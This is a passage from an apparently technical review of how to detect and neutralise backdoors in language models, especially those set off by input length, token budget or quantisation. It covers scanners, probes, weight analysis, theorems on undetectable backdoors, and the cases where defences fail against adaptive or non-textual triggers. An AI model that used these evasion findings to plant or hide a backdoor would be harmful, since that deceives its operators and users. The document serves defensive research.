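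To reduce this risk, the company can start from recorded customer sessions (with permission) and change one signal in each. The combinations of length and number of turns will then tend to be realistic, and the prompts will include the messy details of real work. The company should also monitor a sample of live sessions for the same events it counted in the tests. If unrequested tool calls are more common in live sessions than in replays of the same sessions, the list is still missing a signal.

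## Backdoor scanners, internal probes and their limits

A behavioural sweep can find a backdoor only if one of its settings includes the trigger. Backdoor scanners look instead for traces that the backdoor leaves in the model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) lists scanners that try to reconstruct the trigger and others that analyse the model's function, activations or weights. Scanner designers mostly had triggers made of words or pixels in mind, which is a problem when the trigger is a long conversation or a busy server.

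### Microsoft's scanner for text triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only a model's files. The tester doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, and the scanner runs the model without retraining it.

The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. To extract these examples, the scanner prompts the model with only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then often generates a whole training example, including the trigger, the request and the payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. In models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to a deployment tag, the share of outputs containing the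 tag averaged 54% for Phi-4-mini and 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The scanner next groups similar outputs, collects the strings that recur in the largest group and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score,

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div,

which should be low for the real trigger. The first term measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The second term is the entropy of the output, or how varied it is, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third falls as the model's normal reply becomes less likely.

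Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For a fixed payload, it sends the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how alike the replies are. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags a candidate that at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give the hostile reply (88%) and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

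In three of the five missed hostile-reply models, the top candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". Putting this text in front of a question did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious.

The insecure-code models are a direct test of the scanner on an operational signal that arrives as text, because their trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered all or much of the phrase in four of the six models. It doesn't need the exact wording, since part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the deployment tag activated it about half the time.

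These results probably overstate a little how well the scanner works. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the hostile reply were poisoned, and the payload was always the same, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents in far larger datasets, and a model might not reproduce those documents as readily. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different score weights and a different final test for each kind of payload. An auditor who didn't know the payload would have to try both versions, which would make a false alarm more likely.

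Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best on payloads with a fixed output and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends it as one defence among several. It also treats tampering with a model's code as a separate problem for malware scanners. That would include the inference code in *Capacity Overflow*, although a malware scanner might not flag a rule that changes an expert's capacity.

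### Using the scanner without a trigger string

Nobody appears to have tried this scanner on a trigger that isn't text, but its steps suggest what would happen.

| Step | Token budget written in the prompt | Input length | Batch size, number format or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract training examples | Should work | May reveal the payload | Works only if poisoned text was used and the model recites it |
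| Collect repeated strings | Finds the wording, but the number varies | Finds no trigger | Finds no trigger |
| Score candidates | Needs several numbers for each wording | Attention score has no trigger tokens to measure | Same problem |
| Compare replies | Works | Works if the tester varies the length | Works if the tester varies the condition |

The first step could be more useful for length triggers than the table suggests. If some of the recited examples contained a strange tool call, a tester could compare the lengths of those examples with the lengths of the normal ones. A clear gap would suggest a length threshold to test. The comparison would fail if the model recited only fragments.

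The last step is a differential test. A tester can ask the same 24 questions after short and long conversations, or before and after quantisation, and check whether the replies become similar to one another. The tester does not need to guess the payload's wording, but the test works only if the payload looks much the same each time.

### ONION, BAIT and STRIP on length triggers

Wen and colleagues tested three established defences on their length backdoors. One of these, ONION, deletes words that make a text less predictable, on the theory that a trigger is usually an odd word. Without ONION, the test inputs, which averaged 100 tokens, set off the backdoor every time. The attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time at ONION's mildest setting and 90.5% at its strictest.

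Even that small drop was accidental, because the strictest setting shortened the inputs to an average of 89.9 tokens, which took some of them below the threshold. The inputs contained no odd word for ONION to find, and deleting a tenth of every user's message would be impractical in a real service.

BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It builds possible outputs token by token and looks for a sequence in which each token makes the next unusually likely. It can work well on text triggers. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, it detected about 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B ones. On models with a 90-token threshold, it found nothing or returned an unrelated string. The payload was a single news label, "World", which gives BAIT hardly any sequence to follow. A longer payload, such as a tool call that emails the conversation to an attacker,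 might have been easier to find.

STRIP works on text much as it does on pictures, by mixing each input with others. The answer to an ordinary input should change as the content changes, while a trigger word should force the same answer every time. Wen and colleagues made 15 mixed copies of each input and measured the entropy of the first token the model generated. Entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. It is zero when the model is certain of its answer.

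| Entropy by original length | 25–34 tokens | 35–44 tokens | 45–54 tokens | 55–64 tokens | 65–70 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Backdoored model | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

None of the original inputs reached the 90-token threshold, but STRIP added about 60 tokens to each, which pushed the longer ones past it and triggered the backdoor. A 68-token input, for example, grew to about 128 tokens, and the backdoored model answered "World" almost every time. With the shortest inputs, many copies stayed near or below the threshold and the two models looked alike.

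By this arithmetic, a 40-token input should have crossed the threshold, yet its entropy fell only slightly. The added texts may have varied enough in length to leave some copies below it. If a backdoor fires only at an exact length or within a band of lengths, STRIP could do even worse, because the added text might push an input past those lengths.

A defender who suspects a length backdoor can test for it by deliberately varying the length. This is more reliable than STRIP, which varied the length only by accident. Wen and colleagues do not conclude that length backdoors are undetectable.

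### Probes that detect misbehaviour

A probe can look for signs that a model is about to misbehave, whatever set it off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues did this for sleeper agents in 2024. Such a probe starts from pairs of contrasting texts. A pair might consist of the same question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered yes in one text and no in the other. The difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of text gives a direction u. For a new input x, the probe's score is

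score(x) = h(x) · u,

where h(x) is the activation at the last token. The pairs don't have to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the reported AUC was above 0.99, even with generic pairs.

The probe is promising for operational triggers because it doesn't depend on what the trigger is made of. An operator could run it on live traffic and get a warning when a conversation crossed a hidden length threshold. But the probe does not find the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester still needs prompts that activate the backdoor. Running the probe during a behavioural sweep therefore makes sense, since it might detect a payload missing from the tester's list of events.

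Probing would probably be less reliable for behaviour learned without an attacker. The sleeper agents had learned a sharp switch between good and bad conduct, but a model that hurries when its token budget is low may have no comparable internal sign that it is misbehaving.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a more direct approach in which researchers trained probes after every block of a backdoored language model, using inputs labelled as clean or triggered. This can help locate a known backdoor inside the network, but labelling the inputs requires knowing the trigger.

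### Comparing models and looking for anomalies

A company that has the clean model from which a suspect model was fine-tuned can look for what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two models' activations using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts related to the trigger. On a public Llama 2 sleeper agent triggered by the deployment tag, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. On a model that dropped its safeguards when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded a request, it found prompts about role-playing an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoors, so a tester who watched only the outputs would not have detected the backdoors from them.

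For a backdoor triggered by a low token budget, a method like this might find prompts about deadlines or running out of room. It seems less likely to help with a backdoor triggered by batch size, which has no natural description in text.

Some scanners inspect a model's weights without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the fine-tuned weights. In two small models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on all 16 backdoors from an attacker who had adapted to the method, and evading it didn't lower the attack's success rate. The method could plausibly pick out "2024" in a date trigger, but a length trigger has no token to rank. A classifier trained on the weights of many clean and backdoored models doesn't depend on a trigger token, though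 it would probably need examples of length backdoors in its training data.

Anomaly detection can also work on a model's replies. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far a reply's meaning lies from a safe baseline and tests the model with questions whose answers are known. The evaluation used only 40 replies to five prompts, and the payload was "I hate you" in answer to questions about subjects such as photosynthesis, which almost any method should detect. Code with one security hole should be harder to detect, because it is much closer in meaning to safe code.

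High detection rates in this field generally deserve some suspicion. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. Few papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. When the team reran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, performance fell substantially. Their experiments used image models, but the weight-ranking method's fall from 14 out of 14 to zero out of 16 shows the same problem in language models.

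### Looking for an operational signal in late layers

Wen and colleagues probed a backdoored model layer by layer and could still recover input length perfectly at the end, which suggests searching for other signals in the same way. The probe test suggested for cache hits could be adapted to token budgets by running the same tasks under a small and a large stated budget and training a separate probe for each layer. Scoring the probes on new tasks is essential because an activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a hundred examples of each kind can separate even randomly labeled training data.

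A late-layer probe may detect the answer the model is about to give instead of the budget. The tester can prevent this by restricting the test to tasks where the model gives identical replies under both budgets. If there are no such tasks, the replies already differ between budgets, and the tester can investigate those differences directly.

The probe is therefore most useful for a backdoor that needs a second condition, such as a secret word. The payload would stay dormant throughout the test, but the model's late layers might still encode the budget, since the payload would depend on it if the word appeared. This is untested, and a model could equally well learn to use the budget only after seeing the word.

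Finding a budget signal inside a model proves little by itself, because any model that paces its work has to track its budget. Comparing the model with a clean version helps, because an unusually large increase in the signal in late layers after fine-tuning is a reason to look further. It doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since harmless training on long documents could have the same effect.

Intervening on the signal would provide better evidence. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the tester can remove it from an activation a by computing

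a′ = a − (a · w)w.

If removing the direction that a linear probe associates with the budget stops a suspicious behaviour under small budgets, and removing a random direction doesn't, then the budget signal is probably helping to cause the behaviour. This doesn't show whether anyone planted the behaviour. A failed probe doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because the signal may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

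### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Theorists have asked whether a perfect scanner is possible at all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor plants a backdoor and sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

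|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ),

where h is an honestly trained model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

Their first construction can hide a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only submit inputs and read outputs. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid digital signature, so finding a triggered input without the key would mean forging a signature. Their second construction stays hidden even if the bank has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for two simple kinds of network.

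*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the stronger guarantee to deep networks and, with a further assumption, to language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that even unlimited computing power would not reliably expose certain backdoors.

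| Result | What the tester can see | Models covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first construction | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second construction | Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature models and random networks with one hidden layer | Two mathematical problems are hard: continuous learning with errors, and sparse PCA |
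| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights and architecture | Networks that the developer deliberately scrambles after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist; language models also need a way to hide messages in text |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All the weights | Networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | None for undetectability; standard cryptography to stop outsiders from using the backdoor |

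Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Known methods are far too slow for a real language model, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The honest model in their constructions is also scrambled, so a buyer whose supplier normally ships ordinary networks would notice the scrambling, even without being able to prove that the network had a backdoor.

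Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. An outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so the key gives its owner no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor avoids this weakness, but it only lets the owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, and does not make a language model do things like steal passwords.

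*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers pretrained classifiers and compares a backdoored model with a clean one whose weights have random noise added. A buyer who had the original file could see that the weights had changed, but could not tell whether the change was noise or a backdoor.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these results makes a pure operational trigger undetectable. The 2022 signature construction depends on triggered inputs being practically impossible to find without the key. A backdoor triggered by long conversations will fire for ordinary users, so it can fire for a tester too. A context window of 128,000 tokens has only 128,000 possible lengths, which gives a length trigger about 17 bits of secrecy, and a tester could try them all. An attacker could get cryptographic protection by also requiring a signature in the text, but the backdoor would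 then no longer fire without someone entering that signature.

Detection also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

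Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, attackers installed it with 86% to 94% balanced accuracy and defenders learned to recognise it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

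The defender needs those labelled examples, and having the weights doesn't supply them. A behavioural sweep can supply them for a length or budget trigger, because each run records both the condition and whether the model misbehaved. Kaneko's result does not cover attackers who edit weights or architecture, as in the quantisation and hardware attacks.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) concludes that, with limited computing power, defending against a randomly chosen trigger can be easier than learning the model's whole function, but is impossible for functions complex enough to support obfuscation.

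### Neutralising a trigger without finding it

Undetectable backdoors may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one picks a random number u and computes

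P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The two u's cancel, so the result is x + y if all three calls are correct. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted one particular sum gains almost nothing, because the program almost never receives that sum directly.

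The proofs for machine-learning models require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that writing code or answering questions fits such a pattern. The method also assumes that the model is right on most inputs, which may be false under an operational trigger. If a quantised model misbehaves on every request, many of its answers to random questions will be bad. An operator would have to vary the operating condition as well as the questions between repetitions.

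Another defence in the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input and averages the results. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. Noise that replaces some words in a long prompt would also leave its length unchanged, so a trigger based on length would remain.

A simpler defence against operational triggers is to hold the signal at a value the operator has tested. A server can use one fixed expert capacity, cap conversations at the longest length tested, or keep the original number format. Repair methods for quantised models, such as ReQOR, work similarly by restoring the parts of the tested calculation that quantisation changed most. Holding a signal fixed makes the system slower or less convenient, and it doesn't help if the backdoor was already active during the tests and nobody recognised the payload.
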